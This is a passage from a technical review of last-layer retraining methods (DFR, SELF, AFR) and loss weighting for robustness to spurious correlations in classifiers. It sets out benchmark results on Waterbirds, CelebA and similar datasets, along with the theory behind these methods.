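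on the same training data as before, with an L2 penalty. Training a whole network is a problem with many local minima, but with the encoder frozen and the usual losses, this one is convex, which means that any minimum an optimiser finds is the best there is. After 100 steps of post-training, the error of their larger network fell from 11% to 10% on a set of face images and from 1.1% to 0.9% on handwritten digits. On another image dataset, each step took a quarter of the time of an ordinary one.

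The gains are small because Moreau and Audiffren had a different aim. They looked for the head with the lowest average loss on the original data, and if the background predicts the label there, that head may well use the background. DFR solves nearly the same problem but minimizes the loss on balanced data.

Kang and colleagues (2019) came closer with methods for datasets in which some classes are rare. One, classifier retraining, fits a new head on the training data while drawing examples from every class equally often. Another only multiplies each class's weights by a single learned number. Neither addresses groups within a class. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied both to the usual benchmarks, classifier retraining had a worst-group accuracy of 74.5% on Waterbirds and 52.9% on CelebA, and rescaling the classes gave 40.0% and 35.6%. Rescaling cannot change the balance between bird and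 background because it multiplies the weights on both by the same number.

Kirichenko and colleagues then moved from classifier retraining towards DFR in stages. Drawing equally from groups instead of classes raised the scores slightly, to 76.5% and 56.1%. Doing the same with validation data gave 89.2% and 67.7%. These versions draw the rare examples repeatedly, whereas DFR discards the surplus examples from the larger groups. DFR reached 92.9% and 88.3%. Kirichenko and colleagues take this last improvement as evidence for subsampling. It probably is, given the 20-point gain on CelebA, but the comparison does not isolate subsampling because DFR also adds the L1 penalty and the averaging. The ablations suggest that those two account for a few points each.

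Another approach leaves the data alone and adds a fairness constraint to the training objective, such as a limit on how far a model's error rates for men and women may differ. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues start from the finding that large networks trained under such constraints overfit them severely, meeting them on the training data but not on new data. They instead pretrain the network and then fine-tune only the last layer for fairness, which they say is enough to promote fairness effectively with little computation. This is plausible for the same reason that DFR works with 500 images: a single linear layer has far less capacity to memorise individual examples than a whole network. As with DFR, the resulting model does not need to know a person's gender or race to make a prediction.

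### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Each of the benchmarks above has one known spurious attribute. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested whether DFR could reduce general image classifiers' reliance on backgrounds and textures.

To test the effect of backgrounds, they took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a head for ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes. A head fitted on ordinary photographs was 92% accurate for objects on a black background and 86% accurate for objects pasted onto random backgrounds from other images. The encoder evidently had features for the objects, and the unrelated backgrounds interfered with them. A head fitted on images with random backgrounds did better on both tests, and also when the backgrounds were paintings. When the researchers replaced the background of each test image in seven different ways, this head's prediction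 stayed the same in 92.4% of cases, up from 87.5%. Fitting on a mixture of ordinary and random-background images raised this to 93.1% and lost only a little accuracy on ordinary photographs. Some loss is expected, because the background in an ordinary photograph is real evidence about the object.

For textures, they used a stylised copy of ImageNet, in which an algorithm has redrawn each photograph to keep the shapes but remove the original textures. Some test images have conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and shape bias is the share of these that a model classifies by shape. Accuracy in the table is top-1, the share of images for which the correct class has the highest logit. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-C contains photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar effects.

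| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| New head, stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| New head, both kinds | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Trained from scratch, stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Trained from scratch, both kinds | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

Fitting a new head on stylised images alone raised shape bias by 12.6 points, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 10.9 points and made the model slightly worse on damaged ones. Adding ordinary images to the training data kept most of the gain in shape bias (9.2 points) and reduced the accuracy loss to 1.5 points. Once the features are stored, fitting a head to the 1.2 million stylised images takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

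Training from scratch on stylised images produced a shape bias of 81.4%, far higher than any new head achieved. Kirichenko and colleagues nonetheless argue that shape bias depends largely on the head. They cite a network that other researchers trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. Its shape bias is 20.5%, about the same as the standard network's, although it is more accurate on all three test sets and seems to have better shape features. This shows that a network can have good shape features and still classify mainly by texture. But if the head were the main obstacle in the standard network, refitting it on stylised images should have brought the shape bias much closer to 81.4%, so much of the difference must lie in the encoder.

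### Is the final layer sufficient?

The title of Kirichenko and colleagues' paper calls last-layer retraining "sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations". By the measure of worst-group accuracy, that is a fair description of the results on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, where DFR equals or beats a method that trains the whole network. A model can do well on every group, however, and still respond to the spurious cue. In the ImageNet-9 experiment, the original head gave 14.8% of the images with random backgrounds the class of the background instead of the object, and the refitted head still did so for 11.2%. (The first figure is slightly too high to fit with an accuracy of 86% on such images, so both are best read as approximate.)

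To look for the remaining influence inside the network, Le and colleagues compared the weights of the old and new heads. DFR had set 65% of the weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin-lesion photographs. Some neurons that responded to the coloured patch or to the edges of the image had zero weight, and some of the lesion-only neurons had large weights. Le and colleagues conclude that DFR identifies and removes irrelevant features.

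A zero weight doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is irrelevant. An L1 penalty also discards useful features when others carry much the same information, and it discards more of them when data are scarce. The skin-lesion validation set had only 240 images, 60 in each group, for the network's 2,048 features. With so few images, a head with about 80 non-zero weights is unsurprising even if some of the other features were useful.

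Activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the prediction, show why Le and colleagues doubt that refitting the final layer is enough. For some benign lesions with a patch, the refitted model used the lesion and not the patch, but for others the patch still contributed, though less than before. They attribute this remaining contribution to the neurons that switch from lesion to patch, some of which DFR retained.

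Le and colleagues leave two explanations open and do not test which is right. Logistic regression may be a poor way to select the right neurons, or standard training may have produced an encoder that does not represent the lesion well enough. Fitting the head differently could fix the first problem, and the improvement from whitening on Waterbirds shows that better fits sometimes exist. Sparsity might even be part of that problem. A head can offset one neuron's unwanted response to the patch by putting an opposite weight on another neuron that detects only patches, but not if the penalty has set that second weight to zero. If the encoder instead drops information about the lesion whenever a patch is in view, no choice of weights can recover it, and the remedy has to change the encoder. Comparing several kinds of head on the same stored features would be a useful first test and would take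 little compute.

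## Retraining the final layer without group labels

DFR requires held-out data with the spurious attribute labelled for every example. In Waterbirds, the labeller only has to record whether each picture shows land or water. In other datasets, the attribute may be private or expensive to label, and often nobody knows in advance which attribute the model relies on. A developer who has only class labels can still fit a new head by balancing the classes instead of the groups, selecting a few informative held-out examples, or giving more weight to the examples that the original model got wrong.

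### Balancing the classes

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, refitted the final layer on held-out examples drawn equally from each class, regardless of group. Every group lies within one class, so this also changes the balance between groups. The size of the change, calculated here from their validation-set counts, varies greatly between datasets.

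| Dataset | Smallest group's share | After class balancing | If groups were equal | Worst group: plain refit | Worst group: class-balanced refit | Worst group: DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 25% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 4.7% | 20.9% | 25% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

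The accuracies largely follow the shares. Backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are already balanced within each class, so balancing the classes also balances the groups and does as well as DFR. Class balancing comes close to DFR on CivilComments, but changes nothing on MultiNLI because the classes were already the same size.

On CelebA, class balancing raises the share of blond men only to 3%, yet worst-group accuracy rises by 32 points. Another experiment by LaBonte and colleagues suggests that small amounts of minority data matter a great deal. They started from a group-balanced set and replaced some of the worst group with other examples of the same class. With only a quarter of the worst-group examples left, refitting achieved, on average, 67% of the full improvement over standard training. For CelebA, that set contained 23 blond men, 161 blond women and 92 people in each of the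 other two groups.

### Selecting examples with SELF

LaBonte and colleagues also proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which uses only a small part of the held-out set X. It measures the difference c between two outputs, f(x) and g(x), for each example and selects the n examples with the largest differences:

D = argmax over S ⊆ X with |S| = n: Σ_{x in S} c(f(x), g(x))

It then continues training the existing head on D with balanced classes. Starting from the old weights reduces the risk of overfitting this small set.

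One version selects examples that a model gets wrong, with f as the trained model or an early checkpoint, g as the correct label, and c as the usual loss. Another version selects examples on which two models disagree, with c as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second model can be an early checkpoint from the same training run, or the trained model with some of its features randomly switched off (dropout). Selecting disagreements requires no labels, so a developer has to label only the selected examples, which can be as few as 20.

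Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, including those that fit the majority, so an early checkpoint and the final model should disagree more often on minority examples. LaBonte and colleagues confirmed that disagreement selects a larger share of worst-group examples than the held-out set contains. These are the worst-group accuracies after fine-tuning:

| Examples selected | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
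|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Errors of the final model | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Errors of an early checkpoint | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Disagreements under dropout | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Disagreements with an early checkpoint | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Selecting examples on which the model disagrees with an early checkpoint is the most consistent choice, never scoring more than about three points below DFR. On CivilComments, it does much better than selecting errors. Worst-group accuracy on that dataset falls as training goes on, so an early checkpoint's errors are a poor guide to the minority groups.

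On CelebA, random selection has a higher average than class-balanced refitting on the whole held-out set, although its results vary widely between runs (a standard deviation of 6.4 points). On CivilComments, its average is the highest in the table. Some of SELF's gain must therefore come from something other than finding minority examples, perhaps from fine-tuning the old head instead of replacing it, or from using group labels to choose settings such as n.

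### Weighting examples by error with AFR

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) keeps every held-out example but gives more weight to those the original model classified poorly. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the network in the standard way on a random 80% of the training data and use the other 20% to refit the head. The weight on held-out example i is

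μᵢ = β_{yᵢ} exp(−γpᵢ) / Σⱼ β_{yⱼ} exp(−γpⱼ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the original model gave to the correct class, and β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class y. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1. AFR calculates the weights once and then solves

minimise over w and b: Σᵢ μᵢ ℓ(w·h(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ(‖w − w₀‖² + (b − b₀)²)

where w₀ and b₀ belong to the old head. The second term limits how far the new head can move from the old one, which reduces overfitting and protects accuracy on the majority.

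The setting γ controls how much extra weight errors get. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets a factor of exp(−0.4) = 0.670, and one with p = 0.9 gets exp(−3.6) = 0.027. If both belong to the same class, the first counts exp(3.2) ≈ 24.5 times as much as the second. With γ = 0 they count equally, and AFR becomes class-balanced refitting.

The errors must come from data the network has not seen, because a fully trained network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly. On new data, errors are much more common in the minority groups, where the background misleads the model. In the repeated Waterbirds experiment described earlier, standard training misclassified 27.1% of waterbirds on land but 0.4% of landbirds on land. In new data with the same group proportions as the training set, waterbirds on land would account for slightly more errors than landbirds on land, although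 landbirds on land outnumber them by more than 60 to 1. With γ set to 4.4, each of the four Waterbirds groups gets between 15% and 31% of the total weight, whereas their shares of the images range from 1% to 73%.

| Dataset | Worst group: standard | Worst group: AFR | Worst group: DFR | Mean: standard | Mean: AFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 90.4% | 92.9% | 97.3% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 82.0% | 88.3% | 95.6% | 91.3% |
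| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.7% | 82.4% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 57.4% | 68.7% | 70.1% | 92.6% | 89.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4% | 56.0% | 59.8% | 95.3% | 70.1% |

AFR is within four points of DFR on every dataset except CelebA and adds about 6% to the time needed for standard training. On the X-rays, where the task is to detect pneumonia and the spurious attribute is which of two collections an image came from, mean accuracy falls by 25 points. (DFR lowers it further, to 64.2%.)

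The approach is limited on CelebA because the original model also does poorly on blond women, who outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1 and so receive most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to find weights that would balance the groups, using only the original model's predictions and the class labels, but it failed. When they used the true groups to set the weights, worst-group accuracy reached 86%. A different formula for the weights is therefore unlikely to help much on CelebA without group labels.

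### When the label is wrong

A mislabelled example also gets a low p, because the model assigns little probability to the recorded class. Suppose a class has 1,000 held-out examples: 930 typical ones with p = 0.9, 50 minority examples with p = 0.1, and 20 mislabelled examples from another class, also with p = 0.1. With γ = 4, the minority examples' share of the weight rises from 5% to 46%, and the mislabelled examples' share rises from 2% to 19%.

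These errors can lead the head to rely less on the bird. A landbird on water is evidence that the bird is informative and the background is unreliable. A waterbird on water mislabelled "landbird" is equally strong evidence against both features. A larger γ can make this worse. In a mislabelled majority example, p may be as low as 0.01 because both the bird and the background contradict the label, while a difficult minority example might have p = 0.3. The mislabelled example then gets about 3 times as much weight at γ = 4 and 330 times as much at γ = 20.

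AFR tolerates some label noise, since Waterbirds is known to contain incorrect labels. But Qiu and colleagues did not vary the number of wrong labels, so their results do not show how many AFR can tolerate. LaBonte and colleagues note that selecting errors favours the most difficult or noisiest examples. After SELF fine-tuned the head on selected errors, the head's accuracy on those examples was very low, reaching 0% in some cases on MultiNLI. Yet selecting errors gave the best test results on MultiNLI, so examples that the head can't fit may still be useful. Selecting disagreements is less exposed to wrong labels because it ignores the label. If both models confidently give a mislabelled picture the same class, SELF is unlikely to choose it.

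### The "free lunch"

Developers often have no separate held-out set, so LaBonte and colleagues split the training data at random, trained the network on 95% of it, and refitted the final layer with class balancing on the other 5%. They used no group labels, even for tuning. Compared with class-balanced training of the whole network on all the data, refitting raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. It lowered accuracy for the worst group on MultiNLI, where they suspect that the network needed the extra training data. The gain was puzzling because both parts of the split had the same imbalance between groups. They called it a "free lunch" and left the explanation to later work.

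Hill and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the original result, began with an explanation based on neural collapse, in which the features of all the training examples in a class shrink towards the class average. Majority examples dominate that average, so a head fitted to collapsed features would suit the majority. The features of held-out examples do not collapse, so a new head fitted to them could still take account of the minority. Refitting by gradient descent would then gradually approach the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples, which under some conditions also gives the best worst-group accuracy.

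They measured collapse with

NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class averages, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average, and ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse would bring NC₁ to zero. It dropped early in training and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

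There was also little evidence that wide margins explained the gain. If they did, groups with a larger minimum margin in the held-out data should have had higher test accuracy, but the correlations were below 0.3 on Waterbirds, close to zero on CivilComments, and at most about 0.5 on the other two datasets. The refitted head also had not reached the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

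The experiment by Hill and colleagues described earlier suggested instead that refitting helps because the held-out set is better balanced. As they varied the group balance, the worst-group accuracy of refitted models rose and fell with that of models trained in the standard way, with an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The relation was weaker on MultiNLI (0.74 to 0.87) and erratic on CelebA (0.35 to 0.93). Correlation alone would not rule out a constant benefit from refitting. A more direct test was to refit on a held-out set with the same imbalance as the training data and no class balancing. On all four datasets, this either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of the result from standard training.

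Hill and colleagues attribute much of the gain that LaBonte and colleagues saw to a weak baseline. The original experiments balanced the classes by sampling rare ones more often, which can sharply reduce worst-group accuracy when the whole network is trained this way on CelebA or CivilComments. Refitting a linear head does not have this problem, so it recovers roughly the accuracy that a better form of class balancing would have given from the start. For Waterbirds, Hill and colleagues point to the better-balanced validation images used for refitting. That explains the class-balanced result in the first table above, but not the gain that LaBonte and colleagues report when both parts of the split came from the training set. A few combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments also beat every fully trained model by at least one standard deviation, so group balance explains most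 of the gain, but perhaps not all of it.

### How much balance is enough

The held-out set does not have to contain equal groups. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, study a simplified model in which the core and spurious features each follow a bell curve. A group's accuracy is

½[1 + erf((m₁ + sτm₂ + yb) / √(2(m₁ + τ²m₂)))]

Here m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the core and spurious features separate their two values, τ is the classifier's relative weight on the spurious feature, and b is its constant term. The label y is +1 or −1, s is +1 if the spurious feature agrees with the label and −1 if it does not, and erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1.

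The mix of groups in the training data affects accuracy only through τ and b, so different mixes can produce equally good classifiers. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds and 90% of each kind are on water. The groups then make up 45%, 5%, 45% and 5% of the data, but the background doesn't help predict the bird, so the best classifier has τ = 0 and b = 0, as it would with four equal groups. With m₁ = m₂ = 2, equal groups give an average accuracy of 92.1% across the groups, and 10% of the 117,649 mixes that Pan and colleagues examined reach at least about 91.8%.

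They also trained real networks on 343 mixes for each of four datasets. On a rebuilt version of Waterbirds, training on equal groups gave an average accuracy of 95.3%, while the best tenth of mixes gave 95.9% to 96.6%. Picking the best of so many single runs exaggerates the advantage of the top mixes, but the leading mixes still scored 95.4% to 96.5% when they repeated the training with three random seeds.

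Pan and colleagues then changed only the mix of groups used for refitting and kept the number of examples the same. On Waterbirds and CelebA, DFR and SELF maintained their worst-group accuracy with unequal groups, and AFR maintained or improved it. This is useful when minority examples are scarce, because equal groups require either discarding most of the majority or repeating a few minority examples many times. In another experiment, which trained the whole network, the smallest group had 28 images and the largest 6,404. Full balance meant using each of the 28 about 229 times and gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%. An unequal mix used each about 31 times and gave 54.1%. (The same comparison lists a worst-group accuracy above the group average for a different method, which is impossible, so its figures need caution.)

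Pan and colleagues' method reduces the number of minority examples needed, but choosing the mix still requires group labels. It also requires estimates of m₁ and m₂, which they derive from a trained model's accuracy on each group.

### Group labels used for tuning

AFR and SELF fit the head without group labels, but both use them to choose settings. For AFR, Qiu and colleagues selected γ, λ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also ran AFR on two datasets with fixed settings: 100 steps, no penalty and four values of γ.

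| Setting | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| AFR, γ = 1 | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| AFR, γ = 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| AFR, γ = 4 | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| AFR, γ = 8 | 84.1% | 61.0% |
| AFR, tuned with group labels | 90.4% | 82.0% |

Every value of γ from 2 to 8 improves both models, so AFR does not depend entirely on tuning. But the best of the four values for Waterbirds, γ = 4, is nine points worse than γ = 2 on CelebA. Average accuracy is a poor substitute for group labels for choosing γ. Tuned AFR lowered the average on all five datasets in the earlier table, so selecting for the highest average would tend to favour settings that change the model little.

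A few group labels are often enough for tuning. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved almost all of its improvement with five labelled validation images, while DFR overfitted the same five and did worse than standard training. LaBonte and colleagues found that SELF also worked well when tuned with 1% of the usual group labels. DFR can still do better when labels are plentiful, as it does on CelebA.

Qiu and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lin and colleagues that spurious and core features generally can't be separated perfectly without additional information. They say their own results don't contradict it, partly because the group labels used for tuning supply such information. Class-balanced refitting can do without group labels entirely, since LaBonte and colleagues used fixed settings for it. A developer without group labels can still use this method, or AFR with a moderate γ, but can't measure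 worst-group accuracy afterwards to check whether the refit helped.

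## Weighting the loss when the final layer is refitted

AFR assumes that giving an example more weight changes the fitted head. This is true of small models, but a very large model can reach the same solution whatever the weights. A refitted head can behave either way, depending on the number of examples per feature. The theory is clearest for weights applied to whole classes, with one class rare and the other common.

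### Why weights can stop mattering

A model too simple to fit all its training data must get some examples wrong, and the weights in the loss influence which ones. For instance, a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve must miss some points, and extra weight on some points pulls the line towards them. There is no such trade-off when a model can classify every training example correctly.

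Training doesn't settle at that point, however. The logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, gradient descent can always lower the loss by making the head's weights larger. Let u be an example's margin, meaning its logit counted as positive when the prediction is correct. For large u the loss is close to e^(−u), and multiplying it by an example weight ω gives

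ω e^(−u) = e^(−(u − ln ω))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin, which matters a lot when margins are around 5 and very little when they are around 500. Meanwhile, the examples closest to the boundary come to account for nearly all of the remaining loss. Gradient descent moves the boundary away from them until it reaches the maximum-margin boundary, whose position depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

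The smallest case has one rare example at x = 1 and one common example at x = −1. The logit is wx + b, and w and b both start at zero. Under the loss e^(−u) and with very small steps, the margins of the rare and common examples after training time t (the number of steps times the step size) are ln(2ωt + 1) and ln(2t + 1), respectively, where ω is the weight on the rare example. The boundary is the point where the logit is zero.

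| Training time | Boundary with ω = 1 | Boundary with ω = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | −0.16 |

The weighted boundary starts close to the common example, which leaves more room for the rare class, and then creeps back towards the midpoint.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the general result. If some linear boundary separates the classes, the weights after t steps are

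w(t) = ŵ ln t + r(t)

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and the remainder r(t) grows far more slowly than ln t, if at all. The distance from the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. This may be why Hill and colleagues' refitted heads never reached that boundary. The theorem concerns linear models trained by plain gradient descent without a penalty on large weights. It therefore applies to a head on a frozen encoder, but not directly to a whole network or to other optimisers such as Adam. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a formal account of the weights' fading effect.

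Whole networks seem to behave similarly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image networks to tell cats from dogs with 17 class weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256. After 1,000 epochs, the share of test images classified as dogs was not clearly related to the weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is not directly comparable with the second, because the prediction for each weighting was a majority vote of nine networks, which tends to raise agreement. The weights still had little effect when 5% of the training labels were wrong, since the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

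Weighting also failed to correct an imbalance between cats and dogs in the training data, whereas discarding examples from one class clearly changed the predictions. The theory suggests that this is because discarding removes points that may have determined the boundary, while weighting keeps every point. An L2 penalty restored some of the effect of weighting, because it stops the model's parameters from growing indefinitely. But the size of the effect depends on the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton knew of no principled way to choose that strength.

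Weighting can still be useful in an ordinary training run. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, while the predictions of Byrd and Lipton's most heavily weighted BERT models took more than 100 epochs to settle.

### Between the two extremes

A refitted head has far fewer adjustable weights than a whole network, but often few examples as well. The relevant quantity is the overparameterisation ratio

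δ = d/n

where d is the number of features and n the number of examples used for refitting. When δ is close to zero, the head can't fit every example and weights work as they do for any small model. When δ is 1 or more, a linear head can usually fit any set of labels exactly. In between, it depends on the data. Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments cover both extremes, with δ at about 0.002 for the head they fitted to 1.2 million stylised images and about 4 for Waterbirds.

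Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) work out the best class weight for δ between 0 and 1 in a simplified setting in *Thumb on the Scale*. The rare class makes up a share π₊ of the data and the common class a share π₋. Within each class, the features are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction, centred on μ for the rare class and −μ for the common one. The length of μ is the signal strength s. The head minimises a weighted squared loss ½(u − 1)², which pulls every margin u towards 1. Rare examples have weight ρ and common ones have weight 1. Both d and n are very large.

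Suppose that the head's weight vector has length α and extends a distance γ in the direction of μ. With b as its constant, the error rates on new data are

rare class: Q((γs + b)/α)
common class: Q((γs − b)/α)

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The two are equal when b = 0, and the weight that achieves this is

ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1)·δ/(2π₊ − δ)

provided that δ is less than 2π₊. The first term is the customary weight, the ratio of the class shares. The second adds to it when examples are scarce, and vanishes as δ approaches zero. With π₊ = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the customary weight is 4 and the formula gives 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7.

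The formula is easier to understand in terms of the numbers of rare and common examples, n₊ and n₋:

ρ = (n₋ − d/2)/(n₊ − d/2)

With 200 features, 200 rare examples and 800 common ones, subtracting 100 from each class count leaves 100 and 700, so the equalising weight is 7. The subtraction is needed because the head partly fits the random variation in its own training examples. Under the squared loss, each example pulls on the constant b in proportion to how far its margin falls short of 1. At the equalising weight, fitting the random variation reduces the average shortfall by half for the rare examples but by only an eighth for the common ones. The two classes then pull equally hard, since 7 × 200 × 0.5 and 800 × 0.875 are both 700. With the customary weight of 4, the common class would pull harder.

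### How much the better weight gains

Solving Stromberg and colleagues' equations with π₊ = 0.2 and s = 2 gives the following error rates. The equalising weight is 7 for δ = 0.2 and 25 for δ = 0.35.

| Treatment | Rare class, δ = 0.2 | Common class, δ = 0.2 | Rare class, δ = 0.35 | Common class, δ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 9.4% | 1.7% | 12.3% | 3.1% |
| Customary weight (4) | 5.65% | 4.1% | 9.1% | 5.8% |
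| Equalising weight (7 or 25) | 5.5% | 5.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Discarding common examples | 9.1% | 9.1% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Any reasonable weight gives most of the benefit of weighting the loss. When δ = 0.2, the equations of Stromberg and colleagues show that raising the weight from the customary 4 to 7 lowers the worst-class error by less than 0.2 points and raises the common class's error by 1.4 points. Since 80% of the examples are common, the overall error rises from 4.4% to 5.5%. These results do not support their statement that a weight of 7 strongly outperforms the customary weight.

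At δ = 0.35, the equalising weight is worse than the customary one for both classes. A weight of 25 makes the head fit the few rare training examples so closely that it makes more errors even on new rare examples. Stromberg and colleagues prove that the equalising weight gives the lowest worst-class error if increasing the rare class's weight always lowers that class's error and raises the other's. They acknowledge that a smaller weight can be better when the classes are far apart. The formula is therefore better used as a rough upper limit than as a fixed setting, especially when δ approaches 2π₊.

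Discarding does badly in this setting because it reduces the amount of data. Balancing the classes by discarding examples from the more common class leaves a fraction 2π₊ of the original set, so the ratio of features to examples rises from δ to δ/(2π₊). The new ratio is 0.5 for δ = 0.2 and 0.875 for δ = 0.35. The two treatments perform equally only as δ approaches zero. This comparison assumes a single balanced subset, but DFR averages over several, which recovers some of what each one discards.

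These results are consistent with Byrd and Lipton, who found that discarding examples worked but weighting did not. Their networks could separate the training data, and weights lose their effect in that case. A similar effect may partly explain why DFR did so much better on CelebA than drawing rare examples repeatedly, because repeated draws act like weights.

### When rare examples are too few

The formula fails when δ exceeds 2π₊, which means that there are fewer rare examples than half the number of features. With π₊ = 0.2 and 200 features, the limit is 100 rare examples in a set of 500. Below that limit, the rare class has the higher error rate at every weight in Stromberg and colleagues' simulations. They conclude that the best weight is then infinite, again assuming that more weight always helps the rare class. Discarding examples also has a problem below this limit, because the balanced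 subset then has fewer examples than features and the head can fit all of its labels exactly.

Taken literally, the limit would rule out many practical cases. Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on real images by fine-tuning a ResNet-34, a smaller network in the same family as ResNet-50, and refitting its last layer with squared loss on 20 to 1,000 held-out images. One task was to recognise straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of the people have it. With their largest head, which had 512 features, δ would exceed the limit even with 1,000 images.

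They therefore replaced d with an "effective dimension", the number of principal components (uncorrelated directions, in order of decreasing variance) needed to capture 99% of the variance in the features. It was 3 for CelebA and 2 for a CIFAR-10 task of telling aeroplanes from trucks, in which 9% of the images showed aeroplanes. The formula then gives these weights:

| Task | Images for refitting | Class ratio | Weight from the formula |
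|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, straight hair | 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| CelebA, straight hair | 20 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and trucks | 90 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and trucks | 20 | 10.1 | 21.5 |

With 20 images, the larger weight gave a clearly lower worst-class error than the class ratio on both tasks. It was close to the best weight for CIFAR-10 but not as close for CelebA. Even with 1,000 CelebA images, the best weight differed from the class ratio, perhaps because the validation and test data differed slightly. In a third task, with deer and horses, the effective dimension was 9, so δ was 0.45 with 20 images. This was above the limit of 0.34 and, as predicted, the two error rates were not equal at any weight up to 60.

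These tests support using a larger weight when data are scarce, but the evidence for the exact value is weaker. A sample of twenty CIFAR-10 images includes only one or two aeroplanes, so the results varied a lot between samples. The 99% threshold is a rule of thumb, as Stromberg and colleagues acknowledge. A spurious feature can also vary more than the core one, so high variance doesn't mean that a feature is relevant. The formula covers only two classes, so it doesn't provide weights for the four groups of a dataset such as Waterbirds.

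### Why stopping early preserves the effect

If the effect of loss weights fades only late in training, one can stop before it does. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, examine what the weights change before that point. They trained a small image network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Under the ordinary loss, the network distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40 and from the rare digits by step 150, but it did not distinguish the rare digits from each other until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

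To explain this, they replace the encoder with a set of free numbers, so that each training example's features can take whatever values lower the loss. Under squared loss, the network then learns each distinction at its own speed. A distinction between common classes accounts for more of the training labels, so the network learns it sooner. If common classes are R times as large as rare ones, the gap between learning the first and last distinctions, as a fraction of the time taken for the first, is

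without weights: √R − 1
with weights: √2·√(R + 1)/(√R + 1) − 1

Weighting reduces the gap from 2.16 to 0.13 for R = 10, and from 9 to 0.29 for R = 100. As R increases, the unweighted gap grows without limit, while the weighted gap never exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The formula assumes weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, which are milder than those in the experiment with digits.

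Both versions reach the same final logits in this model, so the only advantage is in timing. The correction therefore depends on when training stops, and choosing that point requires held-out data with enough rare examples to measure accuracy on them. AFR combines early stopping with a penalty on changes to the head, which helps its example weights have a lasting effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyze only training data, and in their experiments the speed also depended on how hard the particular digits were to distinguish.

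### Adjusting the logits without training

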